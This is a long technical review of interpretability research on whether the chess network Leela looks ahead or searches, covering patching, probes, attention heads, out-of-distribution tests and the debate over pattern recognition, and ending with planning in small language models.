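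In this head, the first move's landing square often received information from the third move's landing square with a large attention weight (in the example, the weight from h4 to g6). This weight was the largest of the head's 4,096 in 29.8 per cent of the puzzles. If the squares had nothing to do with the solution, that should happen about once in 4,096 puzzles.

Setting only this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles, or more than 2,000 positions. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The head's position also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square matters most just before layer 12 and the first move's square matters most after it.

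Jenner and colleagues describe this head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. "Time" here means the order of the moves on the board, not the order of the computation, which all happens within one forward pass.

The single weight cannot be the whole mechanism, because removing it lowered the log odds by less than 1.5 in nearly 90 per cent of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues' analysis of the same example also suggests other routes. They calculated what Leela would play if the layers after a given point added nothing. The table gives the probabilities, in per cent, for the knight sacrifice and for a rook move to c4, which attacks the black queen.

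| After layer | Knight to g6 | Rook to c4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 69.4 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 41.7 |
| 8 | 10.8 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 5.1 |
| 11 | 35.3 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| 13 | 33.2 | 0.3 |
| 14 (final output) | 70.7 | 0.2 |

The sacrifice gains most of its early support between layers 10 and 12, about where the patching experiments place the transfer from the third move's square to the first move's square. But it is already the most likely move at layer 9, and its probability more than doubles at layer 11, before L12H12 acts. Some of its support must therefore come from other heads, or from features of the position unrelated to the rook's later move.

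### Heads that follow the movement of a piece

A player who considers a rook on h4 also has to work out what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads that could help with this. Each follows the moves of one type of piece, so in a "knight head" each square exchanges information with the squares a knight's move away. From attention weights in random positions, the team identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. These are more than a fifth of the network's 360 heads. Leela seems to handle queens mostly by combining rook and bishop heads. The evidence for king and pawn heads was weaker, and the team left those pieces out.

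To test whether these heads help work out the consequences of the third move, the researchers blocked information flowing out of its landing square, but only in heads that match the piece making the move. In the mating example, these would be the rook heads, and the square would be h4. The researchers left the connection from h4 back to d4, where the rook starts, intact. Leela could then still register that the rook can reach h4, but these heads could not pass on what it would attack from there.

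This test used only puzzles whose line continues beyond the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out. (The mating example is too short to qualify.) The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Making the cut in heads for other types of piece had only a small effect, so it is unlikely that losing just any information from an important square would do the same damage. The effect was also small when the cut was at a random square, which makes it unlikely that the heads themselves, such as those for rooks, are simply fragile.

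The 60 per cent is not directly comparable with the 10 per cent for L12H12. For a rook, the cut removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads spread across the whole network, about 1,800 in all. These heads probably also do simpler work, such as recording which pieces currently attack each other, and losing that may cause part of the damage.

Similar components exist in BT4, a newer and larger Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated its layers with many simpler units, only a few of which are active at a time. In their sample, one unit in the attention layers was active only on squares that the player's knight could reach, although it was active on just 61 per cent of them. They found similar units for bishops and kings.

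### Reading the third move from the activations

The patching and ablation experiments show that certain squares and connections matter. For more direct evidence of what the activations contain, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to name the third move. They modelled it on the way an attention head compares two squares. Let t₁ be the landing square of the first move and t₃ that of the third, and let $h_y$ be the 768 activations on square y after a given layer. The probe gives each square y the probability

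$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{T}\,U^{T}V\,h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

The matrices U and V each reduce 768 numbers to 32, and c is a learned offset. For each square on the board, the probe multiplies each of the 32 numbers from that square by the corresponding number from the first move's landing square and adds up the products. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. In the example, the probe receives g6 as t₁ and should give h4 the highest score. If h4 scored 5 and every other square scored 0, its probability would be 70 per cent.

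A second probe of the same form predicts the square the piece comes from. It compares every square with t₃, so in the example it should pick d4. The team trained the two probes separately. The second received the true t₃ during training and the first probe's prediction of it at test time.

The probe was trained on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested on the rest. Its accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same probe reached 15 per cent, while guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2 per cent. This shows that the probe can compute a little from the raw position, but far too little to explain its accuracy on the trained network.

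Such a high figure is possible because the puzzles were selected to have one clearly best line, a predictable reply, and a solution that Leela finds. In an ordinary position, the third move depends on what the opponent does, so no probe could be right so often. The probe also needs the first move's landing square as an input, so it tests whether Leela's activations link a given first move to its follow-up but doesn't test how Leela arrived at the first move.

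The comparison with the random copy shows that the probe isn't doing all of the computation itself, but it could still be doing part of it. A trained network might record that a rook can reach h4 and that a piece on h4 would attack the king, without combining the two, and the probe could learn to combine them. Erik Jenner made a similar point in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a December 2024 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, saying that he would have been wary of any claim about the mechanism based on the probe alone. He thought the interventions had the opposite weakness, because they show causes but need interpretation before they count as evidence about later moves.

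Removing what the probe reads and seeing whether the first move changes could connect the two kinds of evidence. Jenner told Filan that the team had tried this. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed Leela's play, but so did other changes to the activations. They also had no result in which adding a direction from the probe led Leela to choose a different move. Such a result would have been stronger evidence, because a network can fail for many reasons but is unlikely to switch by accident to the move that fits the new plan.

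Sandmann and colleagues replicated the main findings on the same network. They applied the same selection rules, which gave 23,601 puzzles, and repeated the patching, the ablation of L12H12 and the probe. Their probe was right 90 per cent of the time. They also saw the same signs of look-ahead in puzzles where Leela finds the solution in a middle layer but ends up playing a different move.

### Where the evidence is weak or missing

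Jenner told Filan that even some of the selected puzzles showed practically no effect. He had looked at some of these by hand and usually found a plausible reason, but he acknowledged that this might not convince anyone else. Where there was an effect, it was often large, and a move's probability could drop from 50 or 60 per cent to 10 per cent or less. He guessed that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that this makes no difference when simpler features already determine the move.

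The results also depend on the type of puzzle. Jenner and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 17 per cent of puzzles in which the first two moves land on different squares, and nearly all the effects were weaker. For L12H12 the pattern reversed, with zeroing the single weight from the third move's square to the first now having less effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together. They also tested whether the head was sending the information to the second move's square instead, but cutting that connection had an even smaller effect. L12H12 may therefore have a different function in these positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, likewise found that the head matters most when the first two moves share a square, especially when the line ends in mate.

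It is difficult to say how much of Leela's play depends on look-ahead. The clearest results come from sacrifices followed by a forced reply, within a set that makes up 2.5 per cent of a collection of unusual positions. A typical game consists mostly of quieter moves, which these experiments did not cover. Jenner and colleagues called their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the first version of the paper and "clear evidence" in the final one. The earlier phrase describes the scope better, since the experiments show that look-ahead occurs in some positions but not how common it is.

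The experiments follow only one line per puzzle, so they do not show that Leela compares several lines, which would be search. They also do not identify the algorithm Leela uses, and Jenner described two possibilities to Filan. Leela might start from an attractive later move, such as the mate on h4, and look for a first move that prepares it. Or it might take each candidate first move, work out a good follow-up, and judge the candidate by the result. In both cases the activations on h4 would matter and the information would have to reach g6, so the three kinds of evidence cannot distinguish them.

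The experiments also do not show whether Leela's look-ahead came from learning to imitate the search or from learning to predict the winner. When Jenner and colleagues measured the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the best move, the interventions had similar effects. Switching off L12H12 lowered the log odds of winning by 0.49. Another head, L14H3, was very important for estimating the odds of winning but did not stand out for choosing the move. The look-ahead therefore contributes to both outputs, and either training signal, or both together, could have produced it.

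Later work has begun to explain the mechanism, though in a different network. Miłosz and colleagues note that the interpretability findings they build on come from the smaller Leela network, not BT4, which they used for their own training. BT4 also learned from search records and game results, but that does not mean it has a counterpart of L12H12.

Lin and colleagues traced how BT4 chooses particular moves by weakening one unit at a time and recording which later units and moves this affected. Across layers, the information that decides a move gathers on the squares that the piece leaves and lands on, much as it gathers on g6 in the smaller network. In their main example, White can mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. They followed the bishop's control of h7 as attention carried it across the board, along with the opposing influence of a black rook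 that defends the square. BT4 gave the mate a probability of only 28.8 per cent, below the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture with check. They attribute this to units that gave too much weight to a defensive role of the pawn on g2. This account is far more detailed than the 2024 experiments could give, but it explains a mate in one move, which does not require the network to represent any later move of its own.

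## Look-ahead or recognition of multi-move patterns

Leela's preference for the knight sacrifice depends on what it stores about h4, the square where the rook will give mate. Jenner and colleagues interpret this as look-ahead. p.b., a user of the forum LessWrong, proposed instead that Leela has learned a great many patterns, some of which extend over several moves.

### How stored patterns could produce the same results

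On this account, Leela first learns a crude rule that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a white rook or queen can reach the h-file. The rule sometimes leads to a sacrifice that fails, and further training adds exceptions. The sacrifice fails if Black has a bishop on d2, which can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a knight on g2, which guards h4. After enough examples, the rule includes every condition that usually matters, and several of them concern h4.

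A network like this could produce the same experimental results. Patching h4 would remove the information about whether the rook can mate there, so the probability of the sacrifice would fall. A probe could find h4 because the pattern includes the square the rook needs. In p.b.'s view, these methods cannot separate the two explanations even in principle. If a network reliably solves such positions, the relevant information must be in its activations, and the disagreement is about how the network produced it.

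The two explanations predict different behavior on new combinations. Suppose no training game contained a piece that could block a rook's mate on h4. A network that looks ahead would represent the position with the rook on h4, detect that the bishop can reach h6, and reject the sacrifice. A network that relies on patterns might also detect that the bishop can reach h6, but training would never have connected this to the knight move.

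Jenner replied that this is a difference of degree. A network could learn the pattern for these squares only, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It could learn that the h7 pawn cannot safely capture on g6, which would also help when other pieces capture on g6. What it learns from one bishop blocking one mate might apply to h4 alone, to the whole h-file, to all mates by a rook, or even to a rook that traps a queen. Jenner saw no sharp point in this series where pattern recognition ends. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads seem to help it consider later moves in many different positions.

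p.b. answered that the objection holds without a sharp boundary, as long as some part of the spectrum is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the published results.

An experiment on another chess network gives some support to Jenner's middle position. Litman, in *fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing*, asked whether the smallest Maia-3 network stores the knight fork as a single pattern or assembles it from parts. He compared the logit of the same knight move in four versions of a position: with the fork intact, with the enemy queen removed so that the move only gives check, with the king relocated so that the move only attacks the queen, and with both changes. He then calculated

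$$I = \text{fork} - \text{check only} - \text{queen attack only} + \text{neither}$$

If the four logits were 6, 4, 3 and 1, *I* would be zero, because the check and the attack on the queen would each add a fixed amount. A dedicated fork pattern would make *I* positive. Litman found that *I* stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 logits at the end, so Maia-3 seems to build most of the fork from reusable parts.

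He also found one attention head whose removal lowered the fork's logit by 2.9 on average, compared with at most 0.14 for the other heads he removed. His early tests suggest that the network also uses this head for other strong knight moves but not for pawn forks, so it may handle knight moves in general, which would still make it a reusable part. But a fork is visible after a single move, so the experiment shows how the network combines features of the current position, not that it looks ahead.

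### A test on composed problems

To test Leela itself, p.b. used its estimate of the game's result, which it produces along with a move. If Leela plays the first move of a mating line because it has worked out the mate, it should also rate its winning chances as high, whereas the estimate could stay low if it chose the move only because it fits a pattern.

The test drew on 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers usually design such problems to be hard to guess, and the positions look unlike ordinary games, so stored patterns should help less. Removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish left 54,424. In many of these, White wins easily and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training does not reward, so p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. In 1,274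 of those, White mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. It solved the longer mates more often than the shorter ones, although longer mates are usually harder for human solvers and search programs because every extra move multiplies the lines to check. Perhaps, p.b. suggested, this is because composers of short mates have few moves in which to surprise the solver, so they tend to make the first one surprising.

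Leela's estimates of its chance of winning were also low, averaging about 40 per cent when it found the first move of a mate, whatever the mate's length, and about 30 per cent when it did not. This small difference may come from the problems themselves rather than from finding the solution. When White was far behind in material, the average estimate fell to zero, even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move, whereas a player who had seen the mate would have ignored the missing pieces.

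From these results, p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation cannot explain a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles or at predicting results. But p.b. acknowledged that the findings could also fit a mixture in which Leela mostly relies on patterns and occasionally looks ahead.

The low estimates are good evidence that Leela had not worked out most of these mates to the end. They are weaker evidence against the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues reported, which mostly concerns the third move of a line. A mate in four takes seven moves, counting both sides, so a network could look three moves ahead and still miss it. The result on length is also hard to interpret, because shorter mates may have more surprising first moves, which would mix the effects of length and surprise.

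In other puzzles, Leela's estimate of the result does respond to tactics. Jenner and colleagues lowered the estimate by disturbing the same components that affect the choice of move. Sandmann and colleagues found that when Leela drops a correct move in its late layers, its estimate still favours the position after that move in 97.0 per cent of cases.

### What Jenner and p.b. agree on

Jenner attributed the low estimates to the problems being too hard. Leela often picks the right first move because it looks natural, without any sign of why the move works. His team had used the weaker network to filter out such cases.

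If this explanation is right, the weaker network should assign substantial probability to the correct first moves in p.b.'s problems, and Leela should be less confident in those moves than it was on the Lichess puzzles. Leela should also go wrong later in many of the lines it starts correctly, and patching should have smaller effects. Jenner offered to test these predictions if p.b. shared the problems, but the discussion continued without a test. p.b. had also thought of using a weaker network as a filter, but critics could then have said that the selection favoured problems that transformers are bad at.

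Jenner and p.b. disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns. He objected to p.b.'s claim to have ruled out a larger role for look-ahead, because the composed problems are as narrow a sample as his own puzzles.

They still disagreed about what learning to search would involve. A search program needs little stored knowledge, so p.b. expects a turning point in training after which a network discards patterns it no longer needs. Small networks sometimes go through such a change on simple tasks, called grokking, in which they switch from memorised answers to a general method. Jenner agreed that Leela has probably not passed such a point, but he doubted that one exists. He thinks a network relies less on storage as soon as it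 does anything more general than looking up answers.

### Unfamiliar positions

A general procedure should work in positions unlike those in the training data, where stored patterns should work less well. High scores on ordinary puzzles cannot test this. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a language model with 25 million weights only on positions and their best moves. The model solved 71.9 per cent of a set of new mating puzzles after training on 13.3 million puzzle positions, and 2.1 per cent after training on 54,681 positions from Stockfish's games.

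Tang attributes high puzzle scores largely to pattern-matching. The comparison between the two models shows that a model needs suitable examples, but one training set was 244 times the size of the other. The model trained on the smaller set made legal moves only 28 per cent of the time, so it had not learned the rules.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, controlled the training data more carefully. They trained a transformer with about 270 million weights to imitate Stockfish's best moves in about 525 million positions. Before training, they removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has reached the far end of the board and become another piece, such as those where White has three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. This let them test the network on kinds of position it had certainly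 never seen.

They also tested it on starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and on artificial boards with the two kings, two to four white rooks and up to fifteen white knights. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the network made a legal move and the percentage in which it chose Stockfish's move.

| Positions | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice |
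|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Familiar game positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Rooks and many knights | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network clearly learned the rules in a form that transfers to unfamiliar puzzles. All four of its illegal moves in those puzzles involved a pinned piece, which may not move because it shields its own king, and the network handled most pins correctly. But playing legally requires little look-ahead, because at most the network has to check whether a move leaves its own king open to capture.

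The puzzles are more relevant because solving one requires finding every move of the line. The network solved 58.8 per cent of the familiar puzzles and 54.7 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, that gap could be due to chance. A general procedure would produce similar scores on both sets, but stored patterns could too, since a third queen in one corner may leave a familiar tactic intact elsewhere on the board.

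Performance fell much further in the other unfamiliar positions, although the figures probably exaggerate the failure. Each puzzle has one clearly best move, but a player with an extra queen may have many good ones, and the network's move counted as correct only if it matched Stockfish's first choice. In Chess960 starting positions, the network's move was Stockfish's first choice in 22.7 per cent of cases but among its top ten in 88.8 per cent. On the boards full of knights, it was among the top ten in only 13.8 per cent, so the network's strategy largely failed to transfer there.

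Whole games avoid the problem of choosing between equally good moves. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments between the network and five weakened versions of Stockfish, from level 0 (weakest) to level 4. The network came third of six in standard chess, above levels 0, 1 and 2, but fifth in Chess960, above only level 0. Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position, so the network's relative decline suggests that it depends more on familiar positions than a search program does.

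On Lichess, the network's rating was about the same in both games, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and play worse when the pieces start in unusual places.

They also tested the network on Horde, a variant with a different goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network came last in the Horde tournament, although it won 76 of its 250 games as Black. Those wins do not show that it adapted its plans to the new goal, because capturing undefended pieces is a good habit in ordinary chess too.

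The published 2026 version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, is more cautious than the 2025 title. It describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited, which fits the results better.

### Probing concepts in Chess960

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of probe on the activations of Ruoss and colleagues' largest searchless network. The probes had to recognise six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre or a knight outpost (a well-supported knight on an advanced square). They were tested on 240 positions from strong Chess960 games, which expert players had labelled, with 40 positions for each concept.

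Probes trained on standard chess did worse on Chess960 for every concept. With the most accurate kind of probe, recognition of knight outposts fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent, and of central control from 77.2 to 72.9 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues describe the overall drop as 10 to 20 per cent and attribute it to memorised patterns, but the drops in their detailed results range from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

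The drop may also come from the probes. A probe trained on standard positions can rely on features that accompany an outpost there but not in Chess960, even if the network represents outposts equally well in both. Training probes only on Chess960 did not settle this, because they had few examples and were often even less accurate. The study also provides little evidence about look-ahead, since a network can recognise an outpost without representing any later move.

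### Separating unfamiliarity from difficulty

Unfamiliar positions may also be harder to play. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) measured how much value each move lost, in hundredths of a pawn, in common opening positions, positions reached by random moves, and boards with pieces on random squares. When GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, could reason at moderate length before answering, it lost 12 on average in the common openings and 299 on the random boards.

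Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela with two seconds of search per move. Its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 across the three kinds of position, so even a program with explicit search does not play equally well in all of them. They acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate novelty from difficulty. They consider illegal moves better evidence, because the rules are the same on every board. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, made illegal moves 2.2 per cent of the time in common openings and 72.0 per cent of the time on random boards.

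Changing the rules while keeping the positions the same gives a closer comparison. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti did this with atomic chess, in which a capture also blows up the pieces next to it. They chose 200 positions where ordinary habits conflict with the new rule. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning under atomic rules as under standard rules.

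When the models failed to combine the new rule with their choice of move, they most often applied the rule correctly to part of the position but still played a move that it refuted. This falls short of look-ahead because the rule's consequence did not change their choice of move. However, these models can write out their reasoning, so the result does not show what a chess network can do in one forward pass.

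### Between a look-up table and a tree search

Jenner describes the possibilities as a spectrum from a look-up table, which stores an answer for every position, to a tree search that tries every continuation without any learned sense of which moves are promising. He considers Leela far from both ends, and the tests on unfamiliar positions suggest the same for the network of Mészáros and colleagues. That network solves tactics with sets of pieces it has never seen, but its play weakens more than a search program's when the starting position changes.

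A more precise test would remove one tactic from the training data. Researchers could delete every position in which a bishop can block a rook's mate, train a network on the rest, and test whether it still rejects sacrifices that such a block refutes. They could also delete only the examples on the h-file, or only those with rooks, and measure how far the network generalises from the remaining examples. Mészáros and colleagues have filtered a training set on this scale, although tactics are harder to detect automatically than extra queens.

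A variant that p.b. proposed uses a network with two outputs, one for the best move and one for whether the position contains a forced mate. Training would include a certain tactic for the first output but not for the second. A network that looks ahead could follow its own preferred moves to the final position and recognise the mate, while a network that relies on patterns would never have learned to connect this tactic with mate. In p.b.'s view, the second output would almost always fail. Jenner expected it to succeed for a narrow tactic and was unsure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. He added that sharing most of the computation between the two outputs would make success more likely but also weaker evidence of look-ahead.

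Retraining a chess network on a different goal would test whether it can reuse what it has learned. One possible goal is solving helpmates, problems in which the two sides cooperate to bring about mate (*Helpmates*, The Spectator Australia, 2026). The pieces move as usual, but the defender looks for the reply that helps the attacker. A general look-ahead procedure should need only a new way of choosing moves, whereas many patterns from ordinary games would be useless because they depend on the opponent resisting.

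p.b. and Jenner doubted that the speed of retraining would settle the matter. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly through something closer to pattern recognition. Repeating the patching and ablation experiments after brief retraining would be more informative. If the third move's landing square and the head L12H12 still had similar effects in lines where Black cooperates, the mechanism would be more general than a collection of patterns for forced wins.

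## Search: weighing more than one line of play

Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with a single clearly best line, so their results don't show whether Leela also searches, meaning that it compares several lines and chooses between them.

In a forum post about the study, Jenner described how a network could look ahead without searching. It might work out one promising line and, if that turned out badly, fall back on a move that usually seems safe. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, such a network would follow the line to the rook's mate on h4. If a pawn on h6 prevented the mate, it would reject the sacrifice and perhaps attack the black queen with the rook instead, without working out what would happen next.

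The difference matters when the second move is better than it first looks. Suppose the network scores the sacrifice at 0.6 and plays any line that scores above 0.5. Even if the rook move leads by force to a position worth 0.9, the network will play the sacrifice, because it never examined the rook move. A network that searches would play the rook move instead. Evidence of search therefore has to show that the later moves of one line affect whether the network chooses another.

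### An informal test with two mates

Filan asked Jenner whether blocking one route to mate would make Leela take another. Jenner replied that the team had once tried something similar on a few puzzles, each with two first moves that lead to much the same mate. Leela's estimate of the result stayed high when they disturbed one of the moves, but disturbing both lowered it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Jenner saw this as a sign that Leela uses a logical "or", or a maximum, when it evaluates a position.

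A search program takes a maximum of this kind, because a position is worth as much as its best move. But a network that only adds up signals can give similar results. Suppose the log odds of winning are −2 without a mate, and each available mate adds 4. The chance of winning is then 12 per cent with no mate, 88 per cent with one and 99.8 per cent with two. Removing one of the two mates lowers the chance by about 12 percentage points, and removing both lowers it by about 88.

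The team never published the test as an experiment because they had no easy way to find many such puzzles automatically. The test is a hint that Leela compares lines, and Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes does.

### How far ahead the lines reach

Cruz studied the same network on longer lines of play and on positions that offer two lines. Because the original results varied with the type of puzzle, Cruz sorted the puzzles by which landing squares recur. The squares are numbered in order of first use, and a move to a square already used repeats that square's number. In the knight sacrifice, the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4, so the puzzle is a 112. If all three pieces landed on different squares, it would be a 123. In a 122, the player's second move captures the piece the opponent just moved.

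Cruz then patched the landing squares of the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth moves. Patching the fifth move's square lowered the log odds of the correct first move in most puzzle types. The effect was strong for 11223, moderate for 11234 and barely visible for 11233.

The size of the effect seems to depend on the last three moves. It was largest when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves elsewhere, and smallest when the player's last move captures the piece that has just moved. The order is the same for the third move (112, then 123, then 122) and roughly the same for the seventh. Cruz infers that the network handles the three distances with similar mechanisms. This is some evidence against the idea that Leela has stored a separate pattern for each tactic, although Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish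 true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

No single component does this in every type of puzzle. In type 112 puzzles, where L12H12 matters most, patching it lowered the log odds by 0.73 on average, which would reduce a move's probability from 50 to 33 per cent. No head stood out in types 122 and 123. In some five-move puzzles, another head, L12H17, mattered most, and it was more active in lines that do not end in mate.

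Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead. For the seventh move in 1123456 puzzles, the probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network, and patching that move's square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. However, the seven-move puzzles were selected by requiring Leela to give at least 50 per cent probability to the first three moves, but not to the later ones. Leela may not have found the later moves in some of these puzzles, which would also make those moves hard to read from its activations.

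The accuracy of the newer Leela network, BT4, does not drop suddenly at seven moves. Lin and colleagues tested it without search on puzzles that end in mate. It solved 99.6 per cent of mates in one, 97.0 per cent of mates in two, 89.0 per cent of mates in three, 77.6 per cent of mates in four and 70.7 per cent of mates in five. Counting both players' moves, a mate in four takes seven moves and a mate in five takes nine. These scores do not measure look-ahead directly, since a network can find a good first move without working out the mate.

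### Positions with two attractive lines

To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz needed positions in which it gave each of two moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. After either move, it also had to give at least 70 per cent to one reply and then to one follow-up. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's recorded solution, which could not be a mate, and the first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

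For the patching, Cruz altered each board so that Leela became much less likely to choose either first move. Copying one square's activations from the altered board could then damage one line and leave the other intact. Patching the first move's square in one line strongly raised the odds of the other line, as expected, because Leela computes a move's logit partly from its landing square. More tellingly, patching the *third* move's square in one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, and this effect appeared in both directions.

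This is the best published evidence that Leela weighs more than one line, but the comparison may be very simple. Suppose Leela gives two moves a probability of 45 per cent each and all others 10 per cent in total. If a patch lowers the second move's logit by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the softmax that turns logits into probabilities raises the first move to 63 per cent and lowers the second to 23 per cent. Leela could therefore score each line separately, with the help of that line's third move, and compare the lines only in the softmax. That would still be search in a minimal sense, because the later moves of both lines would affect the choice.

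The averages could also come from a network that examines only one line per position. If it examined the recorded solution in some puzzles and the alternative in others, the average effect would still appear in both directions. Only results from individual puzzles could rule this out. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, and the samples were small. Cruz reports results for four types of puzzle, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, but excludes types with 50 or fewer in the rest of the study.

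The attention head L12H12 gives some independent support. It carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square even in puzzles where Leela ranks another move above the recorded solution, so the network can represent the follow-up to a move it ranks lower. When there are two lines of play, the head seems to carry information within each line and passes little between them.

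Cruz did find such crossing in a few handmade positions with two different mates in two. No puzzle in the Lichess collection has two such mates, and Leela sometimes missed both, so these positions may be too unusual to show how Leela normally works.

### Separate pathways for rival moves

Lin and colleagues looked at rival moves in BT4 without choosing squares or heads in advance. They used sparse features, the simple units with which they had approximated the network's layers. Each attention or feed-forward layer has 16,384 of these features, and only 30 are active on any square. The approximation captures more than 60 per cent of the variance in each layer's output, but it misses part of what the network does.

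A move's *pathway* is the set of features that change the move's probability most when switched off. The researchers used three measures to compare the pathways of the two most likely moves in many positions.

The first, path overlap, is the share of features that two pathways have in common:

$$O(V_1,V_2) = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

Each pathway has 100 features in this comparison, and the overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two pathways together. If they share 13, the overlap is 13/187, or about 7 per cent. The average was 7.05 per cent in ordinary positions, 1.63 per cent where BT4 strongly favoured one move, and 8.39 per cent where it favoured no move clearly. For two moves that start from the same square, it was 13.7 per cent. Random sets of features would overlap by 0.17 per cent.

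The other two measures use the effect of an earlier feature i on the activation a of a later feature j:

$$\text{Eff}(i,j) = \frac{a_j^{\text{off}} - a_j}{a_j}$$

Here $a_j^{\text{off}}$ is the activation of feature j when feature i is off. *Path cohesion* is the average effect between features in the same pathway, and *path coupling* is the average effect between features in different pathways. In positions where BT4's output strongly favoured one move, cohesion was 67.1 per cent and coupling was 1.8 per cent.

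Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 evaluates candidate moves in parallel. The measures support this, but they do not show that each evaluation looks ahead. Like the older network, BT4 computes a move's logit from the squares the piece leaves and lands on, so moves on different squares would have mostly separate pathways even if the network only recognised patterns around those squares. Low coupling also suggests that the candidates influence one another little inside the network, which is consistent with the network comparing them mainly at the output.

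In the case-study position, BT4 gave a pawn capture a slightly higher probability than a mate in one. A third candidate, a queen capture on d7, was close behind. To test the influence of White's pawn on g2, Lin and colleagues removed it from the board in one test, and in another left it there but switched off the first-layer feature that detects it. The table gives each move's probability in per cent.

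| Move | Original position | Pawn removed | Pawn feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8 | 91.7 | 90.6 |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Switching off the pawn feature weakened a later feature by 37 per cent. The later feature tends to be more active when the player's queen is protected, so Lin and colleagues suggest that BT4 then treated the queen as unprotected and became more likely to move it. But when they suppressed the later feature directly, the probabilities of the two queen moves rose by only 3.62 and 2.03 per cent. This accounts for little of the change and does not explain why the queen capture on d7 almost disappeared. The case shows that one shared feature can reverse the order of the candidate moves, even though their pathways are mostly separate.

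Another of their examples does involve look-ahead along one line, so this ability is not unique to the older network. In Jenner and colleagues' knight sacrifice, BT4's pathway includes features on h4 that represent an attack by the rook, and a feature in the last layer passes this information to g6. The pathway also includes the h7 pawn's control of g6, which allows Black to capture the knight.

### Unused answers in language models

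A language model must similarly choose when a prompt has several correct continuations. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through graphs, then tested whether the models keep information about correct answers they do not give.

Instead of using probes, they trained a separate network to compress a model's activations on the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, and did the same for the final activations at each token of the answer. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

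$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero when one code gives no information about the other, and it grows as the codes become more closely related.

How far ahead the information reached depended on the task. In the grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine what can come next, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens ahead. In path-finding, it stayed high along the whole path. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the activations on the prompt contained more information about the second than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest the models work backwards from the goal, which is also the easier direction in Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs.

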